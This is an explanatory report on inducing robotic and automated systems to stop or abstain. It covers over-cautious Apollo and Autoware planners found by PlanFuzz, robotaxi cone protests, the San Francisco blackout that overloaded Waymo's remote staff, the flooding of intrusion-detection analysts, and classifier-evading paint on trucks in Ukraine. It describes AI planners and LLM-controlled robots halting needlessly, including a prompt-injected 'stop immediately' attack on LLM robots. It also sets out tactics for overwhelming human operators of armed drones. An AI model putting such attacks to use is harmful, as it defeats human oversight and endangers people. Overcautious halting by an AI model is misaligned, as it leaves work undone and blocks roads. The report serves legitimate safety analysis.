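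| Using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle | Apollo | A box off the road | Permanent stop | Probable programming bug |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A person standing off the road | Permanent stop | Misjudged intention |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A person walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | Misjudged intention |
| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop | Misjudged intention |
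| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Safety buffer |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop | Safety buffer |

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw when its search started from situations already known to expose them. A general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. Developers, and anyone else who obtains the code, can therefore check for this kind of caution quickly. But PlanFuzz cannot prove that a planner has no further flaws.

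### The Apollo lane test

To decide whether a lane is open, Apollo's planner starts with the lane's full width. It keeps a 0.4 m buffer around each static object and subtracts any part of the buffer that reaches into the lane. If the remaining width is less than 2.11 m, the default width of the car, it treats the lane as blocked.

Suppose one box touches the left edge of the lane from outside and another touches the right edge. Each buffer takes 0.4 m, so the planner treats a lane of width W as blocked when

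W − 0.4 − 0.4 < 2.11, or W < 2.91 metres.

Wan and colleagues give 2.7 m as the minimum width of an urban lane. The planner calculates that the boxes leave 1.9 m of that clear, so the car stops. The lane is actually empty, and the car would fit with about 30 cm to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the car stays stopped permanently.

By the same arithmetic, the boxes stop the car only in a narrow range of conditions. In a 2.7 m lane, one box leaves 2.3 m, which is enough for the car to pass. Two boxes in a 3 m lane leave 2.2 m, and the car drives on. Even in the 2.7 m lane, two boxes equally far from the lane edges must be within about 10 cm of those edges to stop the car. They don't have to be exactly opposite each other, though, because the latest version of Apollo at the time combined objects up to 5 m apart along the road.

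Better perception would not help here. Apollo's lane test does not use probabilities, so a car that was certain about both boxes would still stop. The test also has no penalty for waiting, so its result stays the same however long the car has been stopped. Under Chow's rule, a designer could make the penalty for abstaining rise with every minute the car blocks the road, until creeping forward between the boxes became the better choice.

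Autoware is even more cautious, with a 1.2 m buffer. Two objects can block a single-lane road up to 4.35 m wide, and on a 2.7 m road each can be more than 80 cm off the road. In the simulator, the car stopped about 10 m short of the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers then read the code and confirmed that the car would never move.

The researchers also tried this one with a real car. They marked out a 3.5 m lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a Lincoln fitted with a laser scanner along the lane. A person drove for safety, and the researchers fed the recorded data to Autoware afterwards. In every frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and planned a stop. This is the best evidence that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data, although the software never controlled the car.

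The misjudged intentions come from similar fixed distances. At a junction with four stop signs, Apollo waits for every vehicle and bicycle that arrived earlier, and it counts anything within 5 m of the centre of a lane. Even a motorway lane is only about 3.6 m wide, so Apollo also counts bicycles parked off the road, which never leave. It has time limits to prevent endless waiting, but two bicycles were enough to keep it waiting anyway. When changing lane, Apollo treats a nearby vehicle as in the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 m of that lane's centre. If lanes are 3.55 m wide and a 2.11 m wide car follows in the middle of its own lane, its near side is 3.55 − 1.055 = 2.495 m from the centre of the next lane. The planner therefore treats an empty lane as occupied for as long as the other car follows.

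### Why the rules are hard to loosen

Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to over-cautious settings or logic and one to a probable bug. A patch can fix the bug, but the other eight are harder to fix because a smaller buffer might let the car hit something, and the existing values may already reflect careful tuning for safety.

They suggest adjusting the margin to the situation, for example by shrinking it at low speed, when a car needs less room. If a slow car needed a buffer of only 0.25 m, two boxes would block only lanes narrower than 2.61 m, so the 2.7 m lane would be open. An attacker could still slow the car down, but could no longer hold it there. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements, such as two objects on opposite sides of a lane. They tested neither idea. Detection also seems incomplete, since the car would still have to decide whether to drive between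 the objects.

*Decictor* (2024) tests for a related failing by changing a simulated scene in ways that leave the best route open, then checking whether Apollo still takes it. This catches a planner that takes a needless detour, as well as one that stops.

A stop caused by faulty perception can look the same from outside as one that follows correct recognition. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) includes a case in which Apollo stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), an attack made a car misjudge another vehicle's position by 0.42, 0.77 and then 1.16 m over three frames. The other vehicle seemed to be drifting into the car's path, so the car stopped trying to overtake. Better perception would prevent both failures.

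Newer robots that take instructions in words have a similar weakness. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studies robots controlled by large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The attacker inserts a short safety warning, such as "stop immediately", into the robot's audio input. The model interprets the words correctly, assesses whether there is a real hazard, and halts. Models without safety training also halted. Defences reduced outright stops, but the robots then repeated acknowledgements, raised false alerts or waited. They still did no useful work, which a test that counts only complete stops would miss.

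*Vision and Language* (2026) warns of the same problem in cars whose planners follow verbal instructions. If the planner gives too much weight to "stop" or "wait", the car may freeze, deadlock a junction, or brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision. The paper proposes treating such instructions as soft constraints, which the planner checks against traffic rules and reconsiders as the scene changes. As with the rising penalty for waiting, a reason to stop can then lose its force.

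### Traffic cones in San Francisco

Commercial robotaxis run on private code, so outsiders can only observe their behaviour. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo robotaxi that was stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block its way. The display inside showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planning software, but they could not confirm this. The car called remote operators twice, and their intervention made the situation worse.

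In 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group opposed to cars, began stopping empty robotaxis run by Waymo and its competitor Cruise by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, they did this dozens of times over several months. Mission Local (2023) followed the group on the night of 8 July, when it stopped three cars, and reported that the group stopped about ten on its best night that week. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that a car stayed put until a technician came to reset it. The activists said company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

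The protests show that people without technical skills can repeatedly immobilise commercial robots at almost no cost. They are weaker evidence about why the cars stop. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson said the group's understanding of the vehicles was incorrect, and neither company answered KQED's questions about why cones work. A cone on the bonnet may also obstruct a sensor. The stop would not count as a planning flaw under the rules that Wan and colleagues set, because stopping with an unknown object on the car is reasonable.

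Daniel and Herbig count a deception as successful only if the deceiver benefits, and by that test the activists had mixed results. They wanted attention, and one of their posts drew about 4.6 million views. They also opposed the expansion of robotaxi services, but California's regulator approved it by three votes to one.

Three years later, a man in Denver repeatedly stopped his car in front of Waymos, set cones around them and threw eggs. Waymo told police of about 30 recorded incidents, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, and prosecutors declined to bring charges. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that the cars treat cones as marking no-go zones. If so, this is a clearer example of a cautious rule stopping a car than the San Francisco protests, though the man's own car also blocked the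 way.

Waymo cannot simply program its cars to ignore cones, since a fleet that stops for a prankster's cones can also drive past a road crew's. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into active construction zones. The same fleet had shut down during a San Francisco power cut, with no attacker involved.

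### Military ground robots

The mechanism should carry over to any military vehicle that plans its own route with fixed safety margins. If its software needs a certain clearance, an enemy can remove that clearance by placing objects that the vehicle identifies correctly. On a narrow track, one halted vehicle could also block everything behind it. Similarly, an armed drone with a rule against firing within a set distance of a certain kind of building would not fire at a tank parked beside one, even if its software identified the tank with 0.99 confidence. This is an inference from civilian systems, and no published trial on a military vehicle supports it.

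The effect on military machines is probably smaller. A robotaxi company loses far more from a collision than from a delay, whereas an army may accept a scraped hull or drive over a cardboard box. Vehicles driving off-road also have no lanes for an object to block. Wan and colleagues noted in 2022 that drones and rovers usually follow commands from a base station and do not plan around their surroundings, so many have no planner of this kind to exploit. This objection weakens as military robots drive themselves more.

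Secrecy gives armies some further protection. PlanFuzz needs the source code, which armies do not publish. An enemy without it would have to capture a vehicle or learn how it behaves by trial and error. The San Francisco activists used trial and error, but they could approach the same cars night after night without coming under fire.

The tests are harder to transfer to military vehicles. A planning invariant depends on agreement about what should not affect a vehicle's plan, and a handbook supplies that agreement for civilian driving. In a war, a box beside the road may hide a bomb, so a vehicle that stops for it could be overcautious or right. A developer must decide how much risk the vehicle should take before writing the invariant.

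## What happens when requests for a human decision arrive faster than people can answer?

When a machine refers a doubtful input to a human operator, the input waits until someone is free to look at it. An enemy who produces enough doubtful inputs can make the answers come too late to be useful. Queueing theory shows that a few extra requests can be enough. The best real example was an accident, when a power cut stranded robotaxis across San Francisco in December 2025. Computer security and air traffic control provide related evidence, but all the evidence comes from theory, laboratories and civilian systems.

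### Ten operators and one queue

Suppose 10 operators share the requests from a fleet of drones, and each takes 30 seconds on average to answer one. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If requests came at regular intervals and always took exactly 30 seconds to answer, none would have to wait unless more than 20 arrived per minute. In practice, several requests may arrive within a few seconds of each other, and some take longer to answer than others, so a queue can form even though the operators are idle for part of every hour.

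When arrivals and answering times are both random, the standard formula is

average wait = P / (capacity − arrival rate),

where P is the probability that every operator is busy when a new request comes in. At 16 requests a minute, P is 0.41 and the operators have 4 requests a minute to spare, so the average wait is 0.41/4 minutes, or about 6 seconds. At 19 a minute, P is 0.83 and the spare capacity is only 1, so the wait is about 50 seconds.

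The table shows what happens if an enemy adds a single request a minute to different ordinary loads.

| Ordinary requests per minute | Average wait | Average wait with one more request a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 16 | 6 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 18 | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 19 | 50 seconds | Grows without limit |

The same hostile request adds half a second of delay in the first row and half a minute in the third. An enemy therefore gains most by waiting until operators are already close to capacity, such as during a large attack or bad weather.

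When requests arrive faster than operators can answer them, the wait keeps growing. If operators can answer 20 requests a minute and 24 arrive, the backlog grows by 4 every minute. After half an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 6 minutes. Delays also continue after the attack ends. If the rate then falls back to 16 a minute, the operators need another half hour to clear the backlog, and if it falls back only to 19, they need two hours.

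A small rise in doubt can cause this. If the drones examine 320 objects a minute and abstain on 5 per cent of them, they send 16 requests a minute. If they abstain on 7.5 per cent, they send 24. The operators go from a 6-second wait to a growing backlog, while coverage falls only from 95 to 92.5 per cent, a change a commander could easily overlook.

Small teams fall behind more easily than large ones. If a single operator is busy 80 per cent of the time, as each of the ten operators is at 16 requests a minute, requests wait two minutes on average, because no colleague can take the next request when one runs long. A unit that gives each drone its own operator is therefore easier to stall than one that pools its operators.

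The formula assumes that requests are independent, but a vehicle that stops on the road to wait for an answer can block others, which then need help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may go. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

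Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and the staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

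City officials remember the problems with the cars starting earlier. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the problems began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo had also begun recalling some cars at about 3 pm, though it attributed this to power cuts at its own depots.

Most of the cars' decisions that day were sound. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But between noon and 11 pm, the 829 vehicles that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counted at least 63 that somebody had to retrieve by hand. (Its summary of the hearing also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis,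 but that figure appears to count stops, of which there were about two per vehicle.)

The 1,593 stops are only a rough measure of the overload. Waymo pointed out that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of them. The count also leaves out a car that waited 90 seconds for an answer.

The delays then spread to a second queue, Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers who wanted blocked roads cleared called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

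Two months later, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, which can work only if the vehicles seldom send requests.

The timing of requests matters more than their total number, as a rough calculation shows. If an answer takes 30 seconds and the same number of agents was on duty in December, they could answer 140 questions a minute. Had all 7,000 crossings produced a question, the agents would have needed 50 minutes to answer them, which is little work when spread over an afternoon and evening. They would fall behind only if the questions came in a burst or if each took much longer than 30 seconds. Waymo described a "concentrated spike" in requests, which fits the first explanation.

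Outsiders cannot check this because Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent, how long the agents spent on each, or how many agents were on duty that evening. It first refused to give even the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the count of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity. All seven companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles.

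Shortly after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the delays might also have come from a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which he thought could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff alone would cause. He noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam the order of the answers matters, because a blocked car cannot act on its answer until the car blocking it has moved.

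Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without sending a request. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Chinmay Jain, who manages the product, told the city's supervisors that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

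This works only for causes that somebody has foreseen. A map of dark traffic lights does not help a car that is unsure about water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026 after cars stopped on flooded streets. The article does not mention an overload of remote staff, so the cars may have had trouble with the driving itself rather than with a queue of requests.

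During the December 2025 blackout, hundreds of Waymo vehicles running the same software met the same kind of doubtful situation within a short time. Nobody attacked Waymo, but an effective attack would depend mainly on the same conditions. An army that puts one classifier in all its drones is similarly exposed, since a disguise that lowers the classifier's confidence on one drone will probably do so on the others.

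### Flooding computer security staff on purpose

Deliberate floods of this kind have existed in computer security for at least 25 years. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. An alarm is a detection rather than an abstention, but a human analyst still has to review it and decide.

Most of those decisions are wasted even when no enemy is deliberately triggering the requests. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit intrusion detection systems more than missed attacks do, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a network handles a million events a day, 10 of them hostile. A detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand raises about 1,010 alarms, and 99 per cent of them are false. A defender's drones could produce a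 similar share of false alarms on a road where nearly every vehicle is civilian.

In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) studied how an attacker can add to this load. They targeted Snort, which compares each packet of data with a list of known attack patterns, called signatures. Because the list is public, an attacker can write harmless packets that match it, a technique the researchers named "squealing". Their tool reproduced almost all of Snort's signatures, enough to trigger several hundred different alarms.

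They listed several uses for it, and three of them bear on referral:

- **Hiding a real attack.** The attacker buries one genuine intrusion among many false alarms from varied addresses.
- **Conditioning the staff.** The attacker repeats a harmless pattern until the administrator marks it as a false alarm, then uses that pattern for a real attack.
- **Discrediting the evidence.** After enough planted alarms, nobody can rely on the detector's records.

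A separate tool called Stick was designed to produce a large volume of alarms. Patton and colleagues reported that it produced 450 from random addresses within two seconds. At 30 seconds each, one analyst would need nearly four hours to look at them. Stick's developer, Giovanni, described it in *Fun with Packets* as an attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection" rather than on the network.

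The flood also overloaded the software. In a message to a security mailing list, *Re: Statefull inspection on IDS - Stick*, the developer wrote that a Linux computer running Snort reached its processing limit and began to drop packets. An attack hidden in the dropped packets would raise no alarm. A drone's processor could be overloaded in the same way if each doubtful object triggers a slow extra check before the drone requests a human decision.

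Patton and colleagues thought Stick was the less dangerous of the two methods because a competent administrator would recognise the flood and soon find a countermeasure. A slow trickle of believable false alarms is harder to notice. In the queue model, too, an enemy who knows that the operators are nearly at capacity needs only a trickle.

The paper shows that an attacker can generate the alarms at will, but the researchers tested only one version of Snort and did not measure the effect on the analysts.

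Their main defence was to make the detector check a packet's context. A normal internet connection opens with three messages exchanged between the two computers. At the time, the detector Snort checked each packet alone to save processing power, so it raised an alarm even for a packet that belonged to no connection. A detector that keeps a record of earlier messages can ignore such a packet. Similarly, a drone could check whether a doubtful "tank" gives off engine heat or has left tracks. The enemy would then have to build a fake that passes both tests, which is more expensive but still possible.

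Patton and colleagues also proposed varying the matching method at random, but warned that attackers would adapt to this too. Martin Roesch, who created Snort, raised a similar problem in *Re: Patch for stick* (2001). He guessed that a commercial rival had merely changed its product to recognise quirks of Stick's packets. He argued that this could work for a while for a company with secret code, but if Snort did the same, attackers could read its code and remove the quirks.

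### Do people stop paying attention?

The queue model also assumes that an operator treats the hundredth question as carefully as the first. The usual worry is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond slowly to a real alarm or ignore it.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, separate two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means trusting that all is well when it is silent. They expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed dangers to reduce reliance, and cite earlier experiments that tend to support this. An enemy who floods a drone's operators with needless requests for a decision would be trying to reduce their compliance. After fifty pictures of tarpaulins that turned out to cover farm machinery, an operator may dismiss the fifty-first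 at a glance.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect directly. Participants judged simulated security alarms in the web application Cry Wolf, which Roden (2020) describes in *Cry Wolf*. Each alarm reported "impossible travel", meaning that one account appeared to log in from two places too far apart for its owner to have travelled between them in time. For one group 50 per cent of the alarms were false, and for the other 86 per cent were.

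The group with more false alarms worked more slowly, and a smaller share of the alarms they called real were real, but they did not catch significantly fewer of the real ones. The smaller share is weak evidence of worse judgment, because someone who mistakes a fixed share of false alarms for real ones will make more such mistakes when there are more false alarms. The slower pace matters more for a queue. If ten operators take 40 seconds over each request instead of 30, they clear 15 a minute instead of 20, so requests arriving at 16 a minute would pile up.

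In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) suggest that the participants kept catching real attacks because analysts grow comfortable with false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like, which makes abnormal activity stand out. They base this partly on personal experience.

Evidence from working air traffic controllers also counts against a strong cry-wolf effect. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 such alerts at five facilities and judged 47 per cent of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true ones more slowly or less often. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

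Useless alerts are common in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in US en-route centres were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports that experts classified 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months in a West African system as false. Data from five facilities with an average rate of 47 per cent cannot show how people behave when almost every alert is false.

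Controllers also watch aircraft on radar all the time, so they can compare an alert with what they already know. Many drone operators could not do this, because they would see a vehicle only when a drone sent its picture. The false alarms in all these studies were also accidental or designed by researchers, whereas in conditioning an enemy is meant to choose false alarms that resemble the real attack that will follow.

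An army should expect a flood of requests to delay answers, because a backlog grows when requests arrive faster than people can answer them, as happened in San Francisco. It is much less certain that a flood would also make operators careless.

### Remedies, and how an enemy could exploit them

Lowering the threshold would produce fewer questions but more mistakes. Defenders can also keep the threshold where it is and manage the questions better.

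**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created such a system. In the earlier example, suppose 4 of the 16 genuine requests each minute are urgent and an enemy adds 8 that look routine. With triage, an urgent request waits only about 4 seconds, even though the total exceeds capacity. The backlog consists entirely of routine requests, and after half an hour a new routine request waits seven and a half minutes instead of six.

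Triage also makes the operators harder to overload. The enemy has to add 16 urgent-looking requests a minute to bring the urgent queue to capacity, whereas 4 extra requests a minute are enough without triage. It is easier for the enemy to make the real target look routine. If the drones rank their requests by the probability that a tank is present, the disguise that caused the abstention also moves the real tank down the list.

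The simplest remedy is to have more operators. With 15 instead of 10, the average wait at 24 requests a minute is about 3 seconds. An enemy would have to add 14 requests a minute to an ordinary load of 16 before the backlog began to grow without limit. However, the operators would be idle almost half the time in quiet periods, and a trained operator costs far more than a tarpaulin used to trigger requests.

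An on-call reserve of operators is cheaper than permanent staff. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that would guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. But a reserve has to arrive in time to be useful. At 24 requests a minute, ten operators who wait 15 minutes for help will have 60 requests outstanding when it arrives. Smart Cities Dive quotes a proposal that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, which would at least show how long help takes to arrive.

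If the same operators serve two sectors of a front, an enemy can delay answers in the more important one by creating doubt in the quiet one and flooding the operators with requests. The enemy can also cause repeated small surges that force commanders to call in reserve operators, until the reserves are tired or commanders hesitate to call them.

**Grouping similar requests** saves more work for the money than any other remedy, because one answer can settle many requests. Waymo's blackout map works this way. If half of the 24 requests each minute concern the same kind of tarpaulin and one instruction settles them all, the operators face about 12 a minute and the queue almost disappears.

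The enemy has two ways to respond. A crew could vary its covers so that software does not recognise them as one group, just as squealing attacks can use many addresses and signatures. The enemy can also exploit the shared answer by showing the drones harmless tarpaulins until an operator tells the fleet to ignore them, then putting tanks underneath. This is the conditioning attack again, except that the enemy has to persuade only one person, once, for every drone to follow the instruction.

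Grouping also increases the harm an honest mistake can do. The report from Markey's office describes a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. That mistake affected one car, but a wrong instruction for a whole region could have sent every car there past such a bus.

**A default action when no answer comes** prevents a machine from waiting forever. The San Francisco cars waited, some of them at junctions. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling off the road, if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. Pulling off the road leaves the car out of service but keeps the road open for others. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe state needs a minimum standard, and that a car that simply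 pauses in a live lane arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

A time limit on requests also helps operators answer while their answers are still useful. Suppose a vehicle stays in a drone's view for three minutes. If 24 requests arrive each minute, then after 15 minutes the wait for an answer exceeds three minutes. From then on, operators who answer in order of arrival are always looking at vehicles that have already gone, so none of their answers is any use. If the system discards expired requests, they can still answer about 20 of every 24 in time.

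The default determines what happens to the other 4, and an enemy who knows the default can plan for it. If drones hold fire when no answer comes, the enemy adds more doubtful objects, and at 40 requests a minute half go unanswered. If drones strike when no answer comes, a flood of requests removes human judgement from the cases in which the machine was unsure. An enemy could then place civilian vehicles among the doubtful objects and use the resulting deaths against the attacker. A cruder automatic test, such as one based on size and heat, avoids both outcomes until the enemy learns what the test measures.

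## Has anyone used doubt to hold back automated weapons in war?

Both sides in Ukraine deliberately confuse each other's sensors, but none of the best-known cases proves that this made an automated weapon hold back. The closest case is the zebra stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in June 2026, which crews apparently painted to defeat the image-recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Photographs show the paint, but Ukraine has not disclosed how the software responded or whether the stripes saved any trucks.

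Daniel and Herbig's test of deception suggests grading such cases by whether they show an input meant to confuse, a changed response, and a military effect. A successful induced abstention needs all three, and the changed response must be a machine holding back.

| Case | Input meant to confuse | Response | Military effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes on Russian trucks, 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
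| Tyres on the wings of Russian aircraft, 2023 | Probably | A US official said many recognition models struggle | Unknown |
| Russian drone that left its target and hit debris, footage from 2024 | None known | The drone's homing failed | It missed an armoured vehicle |
| Unarmed Russian drones flown among armed ones | Yes | Ukrainian crews shoot at them or jam them | Wasted ammunition, divided attention |
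| Dummy missiles on Russian drones | Yes | Pilots may hesitate | Unknown |
| Inflatable and wooden copies of Ukrainian weapons | Yes | Russian forces strike some and reportedly lose time over others | Wasted munitions, probably safer launchers |

In the last three cases, the responses came mainly from people, not machines.

### Stripes on Russian trucks

In spring 2026 Ukraine began using the Hornet, a US-made attack drone reportedly priced at $6,000, against supply trucks far behind the front. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes strikes up to 200 kilometres away. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a Telegraph report, medium-range strikes quadrupled between February and May, and the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. Pictures of striped trucks appeared after these attacks.

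Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint puts the vehicles out of distribution, because they no longer look like the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said that a classifier learns to associate labels with colours, patterns and textures. For a Russian truck, the obvious cues would be green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the invasion.

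De Cubber added that military designers have to keep the categories narrow. A classifier trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. The paint exploits this caution. A model loose enough to accept a truck in any colours would be more likely to accept civilian lorries too, and the Hornet searches for targets on roads that civilians also use.

An out-of-distribution input does not guarantee abstention. A drone's software could respond to a striped truck in at least four ways:

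- It detects no vehicle at all, so nobody receives a question.
- It detects something but is too unsure to label it, and abstains.
- It confidently labels the truck as something else.
- It recognises the truck anyway, for example by its shape.

Only the second is induced abstention. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a notice from his own research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, Humphreys said that the software "may not realize what it is looking at", which fits any of the first three. According to UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*, *The Economist* described the aim as making machines think that the truck is not a truck, which would be a wrong answer rather than an unsure one. Under-confidence attacks in the laboratory can't settle the question either, because they altered pixels in image files rather than paint on a vehicle.

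A person probably makes the final decision. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator select an object, which software may have flagged, and then flies into it without further help. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Humphreys said a human can easily see through the disguise. Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication that Vesti.bg quotes, doubted that the stripes would affect an operator much, as the operator might not notice them through a thermal camera.

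The paint could still keep the operator from noticing a truck, especially if one person oversees several drones. In an invented example, the software flags 90 per cent of plain trucks and 40 per cent of striped ones, and a busy operator notices half of the unflagged trucks by eye. The operator then sees 95 per cent of the plain trucks and 70 per cent of the striped ones. An operator watching only one drone might notice 95 per cent of the unflagged trucks, which would raise the totals to 99.5 and 97 per cent. Stripes should therefore become more useful as each operator takes on more drones.

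Once an operator has selected the truck, the stripes might even help the drone follow it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes homing systems that store an image of the target and follow it. A bold pattern should be easier to follow than plain green, although this is an inference, not a test result.

Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russian crews could then change the pattern. RFE/RL describes a later truck with black-and-white swirls, which may be the first such change. Brave1's spokesman said Ukraine was also adapting continuously, but gave no details. Repainting a truck is probably cheaper than retraining a classifier. But stripes also make a truck conspicuous to people, and an operator who knows the pattern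 may recognise a military vehicle faster.

Ukrainian drone strikes overall did not decline after the stripes appeared. The defence ministry counted about 200,000 verified drone hits in June and 257,000 in October, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). These totals cover everything from soldiers to boats, so they don't show how often striped trucks were hit.

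A fair test would compare losses among striped and plain trucks on the same roads. Suppose drones destroy 10 per cent of plain trucks in a month and stripes halve that. An analyst would need records of about 430 trucks of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. If stripes cut losses only to 8 per cent, the analyst would need about 3,200 of each. Strike videos can't replace these records, because armies tend to publish hits and not footage of drones flying past trucks.

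An older case offers slightly better evidence of a machine response. In 2023, pictures showed valuable Russian aircraft with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft disguised this way. But RFE/RL's report gives no test figures, and Moore was describing models in general, not a missile that turned away. A model that misses an aircraft may also be wrong rather than unsure.

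The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The account does not suggest that anyone caused the error, and the drone did not hold back but attacked the wrong object. If the crew had just repainted the vehicle, they might easily have mistaken the drone's error for an effect of the paint.

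### How much targeting in Ukraine is automated?

An enemy can make a machine abstain only if the machine makes some decisions itself. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By late 2026, automation had spread, mainly to the last part of a drone's flight and to long-range searches for targets.

The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian attack drone, illustrates the first kind. Its software takes control for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In May 2025, another Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, so the technology has probably improved quickly. But when an operator has already chosen the target, the software only has to follow it, so doubt about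 what the target is need not stop the attack.

The large numbers people quote about drones do not measure automation. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, that Ukraine would produce over 7 million small first-person-view drones that year. An operator normally flies such a drone through its camera. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones made 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, but that share includes drones that people steer all the way.

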